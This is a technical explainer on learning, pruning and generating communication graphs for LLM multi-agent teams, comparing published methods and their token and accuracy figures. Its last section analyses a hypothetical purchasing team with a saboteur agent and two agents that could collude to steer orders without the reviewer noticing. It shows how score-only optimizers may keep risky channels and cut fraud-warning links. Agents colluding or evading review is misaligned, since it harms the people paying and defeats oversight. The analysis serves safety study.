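Whether pruning saves tokens overall also depends on the number of questions. Counting only message tokens, this team must answer 70 questions to save as many tokens as training used. With the 10 samples per question that Zhang and colleagues used, it needs 190, more than the 164 problems in HumanEval, and the saving over 1,000 questions falls to 40.5%. These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic, because the formula assumes every training run uses the full graph, while masks that start at 0.5 leave out many links. On GSM8K, which is much larger, training used only about 3 to 4% of all input tokens.

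### Measured savings

Zhang and colleagues applied AgentPrune to five-agent GPT-4 teams built with GPTSwarm and with AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents. The percentages below come from their raw token counts.

| Team and benchmark | Input tokens before | Input tokens after | Change in input | Change in output | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, MMLU | 486,034 | 349,583 | −28.1% | −3.0% | +0.65 |
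| AutoGen, HumanEval | 492,273 | 315,105 | −36.0% | +7.3% | +1.24 |
| AutoGen, GSM8K | 4,327,740 | 3,791,251 | −12.4% | +15.9% | +2.79 |
| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 3,055,230 | 990,312 | −67.6% | −22.8% | −0.93 |
| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 2,736,136 | 745,617 | −72.7% | −25.8% | +0.47 |
| GPTSwarm, GSM8K | 14,005,945 | 3,526,035 | −74.8% | −76.9% | +0.84 |

Two of the printed percentages don't match these counts. For GSM8K, the paper reports that 59.9% of AutoGen's input tokens and 39.4% of GPTSwarm's remain after pruning, but the counts give 87.6% and 25.2%. Those are savings of 12.4% and 74.8%, both outside the advertised range of 28.1% to 72.8%.

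The AutoGen results are probably a better guide to what deleting links saves than the GPTSwarm results, because much of GPTSwarm's saving likely comes from shorter training. On GSM8K, AgentPrune removed at most half of the GPTSwarm team's links, yet input tokens fell by three quarters. Output tokens fell by 77%, even though all five agents still had to write. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPTSwarm's high cost partly to the extensive optimization of its graph.

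Pruning reduces cost by less than it reduces input tokens, because output tokens cost more. On HumanEval, pruning cut the AutoGen team's input tokens by 36% but its cost by only 17% (from $8.83 to $7.34), since the agents wrote slightly more. For AutoGen on GSM8K, the paper reports a drop from $73.21 to $59.60. However, at the prices implied by the other results ($10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens), the pruned team's token counts would cost $72.62, almost no saving, so either the counts or the reported cost must be wrong.

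The paper's headline comparison, $5.6 against $43.7 on MMLU, sets a pruned team against GPTSwarm, and not against the same team before pruning.

Zhang and colleagues report 86.49% accuracy on GSM8K for a complete graph and 95.62% for the pruned version. But only the pruned team had temporal links, so the extra history may explain much of the nine-point gain. Another table in the paper lists 93.80% for the complete graph without pruning, which would reduce the gain to 1.8 points.

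### Dropping agents from a round

AgentPrune keeps every agent in every round and applies the same pruned graph throughout. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each round its own set of links and can remove agents from a round. If the purchasing team runs for three rounds, AgentDropout might remove the payment agent from the first two and have it read the reviewer's conclusion in the third.

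The method has two steps:

1. Every link in every round starts with a weight of 0.5. The program trains the links within rounds on task scores alone, without any penalty. In each round it adds up the weights of each agent's incoming and outgoing links, then removes the agents with the lowest totals.
2. It resets the weights between the remaining agents and trains the links within and between rounds, this time with AgentPrune's nuclear-norm penalty. It then removes the lowest-weighted links of each round.

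Each step needs only tens of training examples. A weakness of the first step is that an agent's total link weight measures how connected it is, not how much the team needs it. An agent with one essential link of weight 0.9 ranks below an agent with four mediocre links of weight 0.4 each.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The table gives average accuracy.

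| Model | Unpruned team, several rounds | AgentPrune | AgentDropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.72% | 66.51% | 68.70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.76% | 90.81% | 91.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.69% | 93.25% | 93.72% |

In this test by a different team, AgentPrune improved on the unpruned graph by less than a point with every model, so it seems safer to expect pruning to preserve accuracy than to raise it. AgentDropout's lead over AgentPrune averages 1.14 points but shrinks from 2.19 points with the weakest model to 0.47 with the strongest.

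Wang and colleagues also report 21.6% fewer input tokens and 18.4% fewer output tokens than the best earlier methods. One would expect removing agents to reduce output, because an agent left out of a round writes nothing. Removing a link only shortens what another agent reads.

### A graph per task and gradual pruning

AgentPrune and AgentDropout both learn one graph for a whole benchmark, so an easy question runs on the same links as a hard one. Adaptive Graph Pruning, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, chooses agents and links for each task. Such a program could leave out the coder and its links for a routine order of printer paper, then include them for an order that requires comparing the running costs of twenty machines.

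*SafeSieve* (2025) starts from a fully connected graph and prunes it gradually, whereas AgentPrune cuts once. It first uses heuristics to judge which links matter, then shifts to experience from the agent team's own runs, so it can gather more evidence before the later deletions. *SafeSieve* reports 27.8% fewer tokens than the fully connected graph at comparable accuracy. That is within the range of AgentPrune's results with AutoGen, so the saving alone doesn't show that gradual pruning is better.

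### Removing one link at a time

With REINFORCE, a link can get credit for what other links did. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* instead tests links individually. Its method, E2-Explainer, takes a graph from another optimizer and blocks one link at a time, leaving everything else the same. The paper calls this causal attribution and bases it on Granger causality, a concept from economics in which one variable counts as a cause of another if it helps to predict it.

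For each link e, the program runs the team five times with the link and five times without it. The link's contribution to the task is

u_task = max(0, Q(G) − Q(G without e)),

where Q is the average score. Since many links don't change the score, the program also checks whether blocking the link makes the team's final answers less consistent. It groups answers that mean the same thing and computes their entropy, which is zero if all five agree and log 5 if all differ. The increase in entropy, divided by log 5, gives u_answers, with any decrease counted as zero. The final score is 0.8 × u_task + 0.2 × u_answers.

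For example, suppose that with the link from the researcher to the payment agent, all five orders use the same account number and go through. Without the link, three orders use that number and go through, while the other two share a garbled number and fail. The task contribution is 0.4. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.67, which is 42% of the maximum, so the link's score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.42 ≈ 0.40.

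Five runs are few for such a comparison. On a question that the team solves nine times in ten, a link that makes no difference would receive a positive task contribution by chance about 27% of the time. The program counts negative differences as zero, so they can't offset these chance positives, and a harmful link gets the same task contribution as a useless one.

Testing links individually can also undervalue two links that carry the same information. If the researcher and the summarizer both send the bank details, blocking either link alone changes nothing, so both can score close to zero. A program that then removes both loses the details. The E2-Explainer paper acknowledges that it doesn't test combinations of links, because their number grows too fast. It relies on the finished graph's benchmark results to reveal any damage.

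The tests also take a lot of computation. A graph with 10 links needs 100 runs per question, or 4,000 runs for the 40 questions the method uses from each benchmark. To avoid repeating the tests for every new graph, the program trains a small neural network on the results. The network takes the question, the agents' roles, the graph and a pruning budget as input, then predicts which agents and links to keep. It can remove agents and links but not add them.

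### Pruning budgets

A budget sets the share of links and the share of agents to remove. The E2-Explainer paper tested six budgets on G-Designer's graphs, with agents running on Qwen3-8B. The figures cover six benchmarks, and the token counts include input and output.

| Links removed | Agents removed | Average accuracy | Change (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 89.63% | | |
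| 25% | none | 90.05% | +0.42 | 1.74% |
| 50% | none | 89.77% | +0.15 | 2.23% |
| 75% | none | 90.13% | +0.51 | 5.27% |
| 25% | 20% | 90.71% | +1.09 | 25.10% |
| 50% | 20% | 89.01% | −0.62 | 23.34% |
| 25% | 40% | 88.71% | −0.91 | 42.63% |

Removing three quarters of the links saved about 5% of the tokens. If the remaining messages kept their length, all the links accounted for about 7% of the total. The rest was text that each agent reads or writes regardless of its links. The worked example above showed a much larger saving because it counted only messages. Cutting links saves many tokens only when agents mainly read each other's long messages, rather than using most of the tokens on their own reasoning.

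Removing agents saved far more tokens than removing links. Dropping 25% of links and 20% of agents reduced tokens by a quarter and gave the highest accuracy. The method also worked on graphs that AgentPrune had already pruned, where it saved another 24.9% and raised average accuracy from 89.51% to 90.09%. Small differences in accuracy mean little here, however, because a one-point gain on the 153 MMLU questions is one or two more correct answers.

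The token counts exclude the masking runs and the network's training. If a masking run uses as many tokens as an ordinary one, and pruning saves 25% per question, it would take about 16,000 questions to recover the tokens used in 4,000 masking runs. The method produces a net saving only for a team that handles many similar tasks.

Removing 40% of the agents lowered accuracy on HumanEval by 6.52 points, from 88.40% to 81.88%, or about eight of the 124 test problems. Average accuracy fell by less than one point, so most of this drop doesn't show in the average. The E2-Explainer paper suggests that agents in a programming team do complementary work, with some writing code and others checking it. At 40%, a team of five loses two agents. If the purchasing team's training orders rarely contain mistakes, its reviewer adds little to the score and could easily be one of the two removed.

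## How do newer systems design a fresh graph for each task?

Newer systems read the question and then produce a graph for it. Pruning programs, even those that adapt to each question, can only remove agents and links from an existing team.

Some of these systems are graph generators, small neural networks that output agents and the links between them. Others search over programs by rewriting the code that runs the agents. A third kind uses a trained orchestrator, a language model that writes a plan for other models, including what each can read.

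### Redrawing a template

The researchers who built AgentPrune released G-Designer, a graph generator, in October 2024. *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a variational graph autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. An engineer still has to supply a template graph of the team, which the encoder compresses into vectors along with an extra node that represents the question. The decoder turns the vectors into a graph for that question, and a penalty during training favors sparse graphs.

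Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, tested G-Designer with GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge. It averaged 84.4%, compared with 82.6% for GPTSwarm and 81.1% for a single call to the model. (The paper prints slightly higher averages for the last two, which don't match its own benchmark scores.)

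Suwannapichat and colleagues got a less favorable result with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. G-Designer averaged 83.85% on a similar set of benchmarks, compared with 81.97% for a single call and 87.61% for AgentPrune. Most of the gap to AgentPrune came from MMLU, where G-Designer scored 60.46%, about 11 points below a single call.

### Adding one agent at a time

ARG-Designer, released in 2025, builds the graph from nothing. It is autoregressive, which means that each choice depends on the choices before it, as when a language model writes one word after another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OFA-MAS*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, write the probability of a graph G for a question q as

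P(G | q) = ∏ₜ [ P(vₜ | G₍ₜ₋₁₎, q) · ∏ⱼ P(eⱼₜ | vₜ, G₍ₜ₋₁₎, q) ],

where vₜ is the role of the t-th agent, G₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the graph before that agent joins, and j runs over the agents already in it. The variable eⱼₜ is 1 if the new agent reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't.

The generator repeats two steps. It draws a role for the next agent, or a marker that ends the graph. It then goes through the agents already present and draws, for each one, whether the new agent reads its output. For a printer-paper order, with invented probabilities, this could go as follows:

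| Step | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the researcher | 0.90 |
| 2 | Add the reviewer | 0.60 |
| | Link researcher → reviewer | 0.90 |
| 3 | Add the payment agent | 0.80 |
| | No link researcher → payment agent | 0.70 |
| | Link reviewer → payment agent | 0.95 |
| 4 | Stop | 0.90 |

The probability of this graph is the product of the seven numbers, about 0.23. As in Graph-GRPO, links can only point forwards. If the generator samples its choices, it samples again for each order whether to include the link from the researcher to the payment agent. With these numbers, the link would appear in three out of ten such graphs on average.

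ARG-Designer trains its generator on graphs that led to a correct answer when run on questions with known answers. Training minimizes the sum of −log P(G | q) over these graphs, which makes the generator more likely to produce them. The graph in the table would add 1.46 to that sum. Training begins with standard shapes, such as complete and star graphs, and continues with pruned graphs and others found to be efficient.

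An easy question can turn every graph tried on it into a training example, whether or not all of the graph's links helped. GPTSwarm has a similar problem with edges that get credit by chance.

OFA-MAS trains a single generator for several subject areas, whereas ARG-Designer needs one for each. The OFA-MAS generator learns first from standard graph shapes, then from pairs of questions and graphs generated by a language model, and finally from graphs that worked in real runs. *GoAgent* adds agents in whole groups. A language model proposes the candidate groups (16, for example) and the links inside each one, so the generator learns only which groups to include and how to connect them. Task scores therefore affect the links inside groups only through the choice of groups.

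### Rewarding smaller graphs

ARG-Designer's training objective treats a successful graph with ten links the same as one with four. In August 2026, Suwannapichat and colleagues published a successor, RGA-Designer, which rewards small graphs explicitly:

r = 0.6c + 0.3 · (V_max − V)/(V_max − 1) + 0.1 · (E_max − E)/(E_max − E_min).

Here c is 1 if the team solves the task and 0 if it fails, V is the number of agents, and V_max is the largest team allowed. E is the number of links, while E_min = V − 1 and E_max = V(V − 1)/2 are the fewest and the most that a connected team of that size can have. For a purchasing team of up to five agents, the formula gives these rewards:

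| Graph | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | success | 0.85 |
| Chain of five agents | success | 0.70 |
| Chain of five, plus researcher → payment agent | success | 0.68 |
| Complete DAG of five agents | success | 0.60 |
| Chain of three agents | failure | 0.25 |

Every successful run scores at least 0.6 and every failed run less than 0.4, so the reward never ranks a sparse failure above a success. Suwannapichat and colleagues conclude that the reward never trades correctness for sparsity, but this isn't true of averages over many runs. Shortening the chain from five agents to three adds 0.15, as much as a 25-point increase in the success rate. A generator that maximized this reward directly could therefore accept more failures in exchange for a smaller team.

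RGA-Designer uses the reward indirectly, which probably weakens this effect. It forms pairs of graphs for the same question, such that the better graph succeeded and the two rewards differ by more than 0.05. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give the better graph a higher score by minimizing

−w · log σ(score of better graph − score of worse graph),

where σ is the logistic function. The weight w is 1 if the worse graph failed and 0.1 if both succeeded. Without this weighting, size would dominate the training, because both graphs succeeded in 80 to 90% of the pairs.

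In a team of five, one extra link changes the reward by only 0.017. This is below the 0.05 threshold, so two successful graphs that differ only in the link from the researcher to the payment agent never form a pair. The reward model can learn about that link only from pairs in which one graph fails or the graphs also differ in other ways.

Next, the program fine-tunes the generator by comparing four graphs for the same question, much as Graph-GRPO does. The reward model scores each graph as a whole, so individual links don't get separate credit. For a new question, the generator draws five graphs and the reward model picks one, without running any agents.

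Suwannapichat and colleagues ran each method ten times with Qwen3-4B on six benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 81.97% | 247 |
| G-Designer | 83.85% | 6,529 |
| AgentPrune | 87.61% | 5,899 |
| AgentDropout | 87.74% | 5,731 |
| ARG-Designer | 87.55% | 3,815 |
| RGA-Designer | 87.80% | 3,032 |

RGA-Designer used 20.5% fewer tokens than ARG-Designer, and the reduction was statistically significant on five of the six benchmarks. The two systems' accuracy didn't differ significantly on any benchmark. Generating the graph from scratch used fewer tokens than pruning here but barely changed accuracy.

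On MMLU, most of the reduction in token use came from picking the best of five graphs. ARG-Designer used 5,554 tokens per question, the fine-tuned generator used 5,056 without this selection, and the full method used 3,875.

RGA-Designer needs training questions whose answers a program can check. Switching to a different language model also means collecting the data again, because a graph that fails with one model may succeed with another.

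### Starting from noise

Jiang and colleagues adapted diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Their method, Guided Topology Diffusion (GTD), first runs standard graphs such as chains and stars on 50 training questions. It uses the results to train two networks:

- A predictor estimates the accuracy and the token cost of a graph for a given question.
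- A denoising network learns to recover graphs that did well from noisy copies of them. To make a copy, the program rescales the entries of the adjacency matrix from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 and mixes in random numbers.

To design a new graph, the program starts with a matrix of noise and takes 50 denoising steps. At each step, the denoising network estimates the final graph, and the program draws five candidates from that estimate. The predictor gives each candidate the score w_u·û − w_c·ĉ, where û is the predicted accuracy, ĉ is the predicted cost, and w_u and w_c are weights. The program then moves toward the candidate with the highest score. The 250 predictions per question replace 250 runs of the whole team.

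With GPT-4o-mini, GTD averaged 85.74% on the six benchmarks, while the best competitor, a search method called MaAS, averaged 84.49%. Majority voting over five independent answers reached 81.89%, so extra model calls alone don't explain the result. On GSM8K, G-Designer used 15% more tokens than GTD and was less accurate.

The predictor seems to matter more than the diffusion. When Jiang and colleagues removed it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.14% to 88.42%, only a percentage point above a single model call. Picking a random candidate at each step gave 89.65%.

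When Jiang and colleagues also made one agent produce wrong output, GTD's accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 0.3 points, compared with more than 2 for a complete graph. They attribute the smaller drop to optimizing for several goals at once, including robustness, but the score that guides the graph's design includes only accuracy and cost.

### Rewriting the workflow's code

AFlow, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, represents the team as a program. A simple program for the purchasing team could look like this:

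```
findings = researcher(order)
summary  = summarizer(findings)
checked  = reviewer(summary)
result   = payment_agent(order, checked)
```

Here the code determines the links between agents, without an adjacency matrix. An agent reads whatever the code passes to it, so changing the last line to `payment_agent(order, checked, findings)` adds a link from the researcher to the payment agent. A link can be harder to spot if an earlier line appends `findings` to `checked`, because the researcher's text then reaches the payment agent without any change to the last line. Code can also contain loops and conditions, for example to consult the reviewer only for orders above a certain price.

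AFlow looks for a good program with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing software that spends most of its effort on promising branches but keeps trying others. Each node of the tree is a complete workflow, and each round has four steps:

1. The search picks an existing workflow, usually one with a high score.
2. A language model reads its code and the record of earlier changes, then proposes a modification.
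3. The program runs the modified workflow on validation tasks and scores it.
4. It adds the new workflow to the tree and records whether the change helped, so that later proposals can build on it.

A score based on solved tasks doesn't register other changes in behavior, such as whether the agents still refuse harmful requests.

AFlow searches for a workflow in advance and then reuses it, so a new question takes a different path only if the workflow's code contains a condition for it. In the GPT-4o-mini test by Jiang and colleagues, AFlow averaged 83.5%, between the averages of GPTSwarm and G-Designer.

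### A language model that writes the plan

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Three lists specify each step's worker, the worker's instruction, and the earlier steps whose instructions and answers the worker can read.

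The last of these, the access list, defines the communication graph. It can name only earlier steps. A plan for the purchasing team might look like this:

| Step | Instruction | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find three suppliers and their bank details | nothing |
| 2 | Summarize the offers | step 1 |
| 3 | Pay the cheapest supplier | all |

The word "all" in step 3 gives the payment agent the researcher's raw web text. Naming only step 2 there would remove the direct link.

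Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The program runs each plan and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0.5 if it is wrong. A plan with unreadable lists gets 0. GRPO then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens used, so setting an access list to "all" lowers the reward only if the extra text leads to a worse answer.

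Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible instructions but rarely had one worker check another's work. By the end, its plans included separate steps for planning, verification and revision, though training had not specifically rewarded these steps.

The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Over seven benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 77.27%, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5 and 70.97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that lead could come from picking the right model for each benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 on two benchmarks, and using the best single model on each of the seven would have averaged 75.8%. The remaining lead of about 1.4 points would come from everything else the Conductor does.

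Nielsen and colleagues also report that the Conductor outperformed four methods that route questions to the same workers, and single workers that revised their own answers over five turns. We can't tell from these comparisons how much the access lists contribute, because the Conductor also chooses the workers and writes their instructions.

In an extended version, the Conductor can name itself as a worker. It then reads its earlier plan and the latest answer, and either returns that answer or writes a new plan. Because a later plan may not exist when the task starts, nobody can inspect the complete communication graph beforehand.

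### Orchestrators in products

Companies have published much less about how their own products coordinate agents. Zhang (2026) surveys material up to 4 May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and names Agent Swarm as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Agent Swarm, part of its Kimi family of models, with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning.

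According to Moonshot, Agent Swarm in Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 raised these limits to 300 and 4,000. The survey treats the figures as company claims that nobody has reproduced independently. They describe the system's size and don't show how well the orchestrator chooses what each sub-agent reads.

OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command center for programming agents that work in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code has built-in sub-agents and lets users define their own, and Anthropic has written about sixteen copies of Claude that together built a C compiler. Neither company has said publicly whether it trains its models to coordinate, so outsiders can't tell whether the division of work in these products comes from engineers' instructions, general training, or rewards for the team's results.

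The survey divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give a task, how agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. Among the 84 works it kept, it found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for deciding when to stop. Only two of the works assigned training signals to individual messages, and only one of those estimated what would have happened without a given message.

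### Learned designs against simple choices

*TopoDIM* (2026) compares a learned design with random links. Its generator chooses among three kinds of link for five agents. One agent can read another's answer, criticize it so that the other agent tries again, or debate it for two rounds. The training reward combines the team's success with a bonus for using a mix of links.

With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, TopoDIM averaged 90.32% on six benchmarks, against 88.98% for G-Designer and 86.13% for a single model call. The test with random links covered three of the six:

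| Version | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | AIME (mathematics) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 81.58% | 74.49% | 74.77% | 76.95% |
| Random links | 82.52% | 76.36% | 75.71% | 78.20% |
| Fully connected prior | 85.49% | 78.62% | 78.77% | 80.96% |
| Full TopoDIM | 87.28% | 80.11% | 80.34% | 82.58% |

Average scores fell by 4.38 points with random links and by 1.62 points with the fully connected prior. The paper reports these losses as 5.60% and 1.99%, calculated relative to the lower scores. The team with random links scored only 1.25 points higher than a single call, so most of TopoDIM's advantage on these benchmarks depends on the learned design.

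However, the random version also randomizes each link's type, so the 4.38 points don't measure the choice of connections alone. In a separate test, adding criticism and debate to plain links improved results by about 2% on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench.

TopoDIM's generator takes as input a prior, which is a graph of relations between the agents drafted by an advanced language model such as GPT-5. The researchers replaced only this prior with a fully connected graph, and the generator still chose the links. The loss of 1.62 points shows that the draft helps, but the experiment didn't test a team in which all the agents talked to each other.

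*Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared generated graphs with complete graphs, chains and stars on seven combinations of benchmark and team, with up to 200 questions for each. The best of the three fixed shapes always came within 1.4 points of the best generated graph, and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the complete graph beat every generated one. On 200 questions, 1.4 points is about three answers, so the test can't rule out a small advantage for either side.

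The comparison favors the fixed shapes somewhat, because Yu and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results. The complete graph scored highest on MATH, the star on HumanEval and the chain on MMLU, and choosing the wrong shape lowered the score by up to 4.3 points. A designer would have to run the team to find out which shape suits a new set of tasks.

Yu and colleagues conclude that choosing a graph from a short list is enough. Their program, Codebook Agent, runs six graphs on 50 training tasks per benchmark and compresses the successful ones into a codebook of up to 16 entries. For a new question, one small network proposes up to five entries and another predicts their accuracy and token use. The choice takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with at least 301 for the iterative generators they timed.

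They tested it against the other methods with GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks of mathematics and programming:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single model call | 77.63% |
| GPTSwarm | 79.57% |
| AFlow | 80.82% |
| G-Designer | 81.70% |
| ARG-Designer | 82.57% |
| TopoDIM | 82.98% |
| GTD | 83.02% |
| Codebook Agent | 84.62% |

Each score comes from a single run, and the gaps between neighboring methods are small. The ranking also changes between experiments. AgentDropout scored about a point less than G-Designer in this test but almost four points more in the Qwen3-4B experiments by Suwannapichat and colleagues.

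The training data contained only six graphs, and a program that assigns one codebook entry to each graph can't fill more than six. Yu and colleagues report that the program never used more than six entries, however large they made the codebook, and they treat this as evidence that few graphs are useful. But the result would be the same if thousands of other graphs worked just as well.

The evidence on token use is better. When Yu and colleagues replaced learned selection with a random choice among the proposed graphs, token use per question rose from 927 to 1,249 on GSM8K and from 546 to 750 on HumanEval. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, so learning which graph to pick mainly saved tokens in this test.

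In their data, graphs with more links tended to use fewer tokens (a correlation of about −0.4), because agents that received less information wrote longer answers. On MATH, the chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as the complete graph. An optimizer that minimizes measured tokens may therefore add links, whereas a penalty on the number of links, as in RGA-Designer's reward, always favors removing them.

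Yu and colleagues, who include GTD's first author, Jiang, also question the kind of predictor that guides GTD. Such a predictor describes each agent by a vector and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the agent's own vector and those of its neighbors. If all the agents have the same role, their vectors are equal, so averaging changes nothing and every graph gets the same score.

This argument is sound for networks that average the neighbors' vectors, but Yu and colleagues wrongly extend it to networks that add them, where the sum depends on how many neighbors an agent has. The argument is also hard to reconcile with GTD's results. GTD's main tests used teams of identical agents, yet its predictor beat random choice by 4.5 points on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues mention that the predictor's input also includes information about the current state of the graph, which may allow it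 to distinguish between graphs.

The comparison with fixed shapes is also less informative for teams whose agents have different roles, because six of the seven combinations used copies of one agent. With identical agents, it made no difference which one came first in the chain or sat at the center of the star. In the purchasing team, putting the reviewer at the center of the star creates a very different design from putting the payment agent there. A generator that reads the agents' roles may have a larger advantage over a standard shape in that team.

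## Which channels does a performance objective keep, and which does it cut?

An optimizer that receives only task scores keeps a link if the team does better with it than without it. A link's danger counts against it only to the extent that it lowers the score. This rule follows from GPTSwarm's objective by simple algebra and is not an experimental finding.

### The retention rule

Zhuge and colleagues maximize J(p) = E[u(G)], the expected utility of a graph sampled with the edge probabilities p. Suppose the sampler draws every edge independently, as it can when the agents have a fixed order and no loops can form. For any edge i, the expected utility then splits into two parts:

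J = pᵢ · E[u | edge i present] + (1 − pᵢ) · E[u | edge i absent].

Neither expectation depends on pᵢ, so the derivative is the difference between them:

∂J/∂pᵢ = E[u | edge i present] − E[u | edge i absent] = Δᵢ.

With the other probabilities held fixed, J is linear in pᵢ, so the best value of pᵢ is 1 if Δᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. If Δᵢ is zero, every value is equally good.

On average, REINFORCE changes the edge's logit in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)Δᵢ. In the earlier example with four sampled graphs, the edge from the researcher to the payment agent decided every outcome, so Δᵢ was 1. At a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25, which matches the average push in that table. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) shrinks as pᵢ nears 0 or 1, so an edge that the optimizer has almost closed reopens slowly, even if it has become useful.

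If the designer also charges for tokens, the objective becomes E[u(G)] − λE[C(G)]. The derivative is then Δᵢ − λcᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of tokens that the edge adds to an average run. The optimizer keeps the edge only if

Δᵢ > λcᵢ.

The number cᵢ can be negative. Yu and colleagues found that agents with less information sometimes wrote longer answers, and in such a team a penalty on token use would favor keeping a useless link.

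Δᵢ can be written as bᵢ − qᵢdᵢ, where bᵢ is the link's average benefit, qᵢ is the share of training tasks on which it does harm, and dᵢ is the average score lost on those tasks. The harm term, qᵢdᵢ, is zero if the training tasks contain no attack, because then qᵢ = 0, or if the attack succeeds without changing the score, because then dᵢ = 0. For example, a leaked medical record has no effect on Δᵢ if the team still answers the question correctly.

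### Four links in the purchasing team

Consider a version of the purchasing team in which the coder sends the finished order to the payment agent, and the reviewer sends only warnings. The team also has a price checker from an outside vendor. The optimizer has to decide on four links:

- **Price checker → coder.** The price checker is a saboteur. It reports false prices, which the coder then uses.
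- **Summarizer → payment agent.** The payment agent doesn't need the summary. But the two agents could use the link to steer orders to a favored supplier without the reviewer noticing.
- **Researcher → payment agent.** The link delivers bank details exactly as published. The engineer wants to forbid it because it also delivers raw web text to the agent with the money.
- **Reviewer → payment agent.** The warnings stop fraudulent payments, which occur in one of every 1,000 training orders. The score counts a blocked fraud as a success and a completed one as a failure.

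The numbers below are invented. Each link is open in half of the sampled graphs, and the team succeeds on 85% of orders overall. Each link adds 500 tokens, which the designer penalizes as much as a one-percentage-point drop in success.

| Link | Success with it | Success without it | Difference (points) | Result without a token price | Difference minus token price | Result with a token price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
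| Price checker → coder | 82.00% | 88.00% | −6.0 | cut | −7.0 | cut |
| Summarizer → payment agent | 85.00% | 85.00% | 0.0 | drifts | −1.0 | cut |
| Researcher → payment agent | 87.00% | 83.00% | +4.0 | kept | +3.0 | kept |
| Reviewer → payment agent | 85.05% | 84.95% | +0.1 | kept in theory | −0.9 | cut |

The optimizer removes the saboteur's link, as a safety engineer would. If token use is penalized, it also removes the possible collusion channel, but only because that link doesn't improve performance. If the summary helped the payment agent with a new type of order, the channel's benefit would outweigh the penalty.

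The other two results are the reverse of what the engineer wants. The optimizer keeps the forbidden link because it improves the score, and cuts the warning link because fraud is rare in training. With this penalty per link, it would keep the warning link only if fraud appeared in more than one of every 100 training orders. The size of the loss makes no difference, since the score counts a $50 fraud and a $5 million fraud as one failed order each.

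A higher token penalty wouldn't fix this, because it removes the links with the least value per token first. It removes the warnings once it exceeds 0.1 points per 500 tokens, but leaves the forbidden link in place until it reaches 4 points per 500 tokens.

Whether the objective keeps a link also depends on how the benchmark scores success. If the benchmark counts every completed payment as a success, including fraudulent ones, each justified warning turns a success into a failure. The link then lowers the score by 0.1, and the objective favors cutting it even if tokens are free.

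### Interacting links

Δᵢ is an average over the graphs the optimizer currently samples, so a link's value depends on which other links tend to be open. Suppose the coder needs exchange rates from one agent and foreign prices from another, so the two links together raise the success rate by 8 points but neither helps alone. Each link is then worth 8 points times the probability that the other is open.

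If both links start with a probability of 0.5, each is worth 4 points, which exceeds the one-point token penalty, so the optimizer keeps both. If both start at 0.1, as in GPTSwarm's crossword experiment, each is worth only 0.8 points and the optimizer cuts both. The objective is the same in both cases, so the different outcomes result only from the starting probabilities.

The value of a protective link is especially likely to depend on which other links are open. The reviewer's warnings may matter only when the payment agent reads raw web text, so they become more valuable as the optimizer opens the researcher's link. A pruning program that has already deleted the warning link can't restore it.

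### Fixed quotas

AgentPrune always removes a preset share of the links, so the sign of Δᵢ plays no role in how many links go.

If AgentPrune correctly ranked the four links by their effect on success, the order from best to worst would be the researcher's link, the reviewer's warnings, the summarizer's link and the saboteur's link. The table shows which links each quota would keep.

| Share of links removed | Links that remain |
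|---|---|
| 25% | researcher's link, reviewer's warnings, summarizer's link |
| 50% | researcher's link, reviewer's warnings |
| 75% | researcher's link |

Pruning removes the forbidden link last. A small pruning quota can also leave a saboteur in place. If the summarizer were also a saboteur, removing 25% of the links would stop only one of the two saboteurs.

*SafeSieve* also has a quota of links to remove at each pruning step. It first groups the agents into clusters and marks low-scoring links between clusters for removal, except those that involve an agent at the center of a cluster. If this doesn't fill the quota, it also marks the lowest-scoring links that remain.

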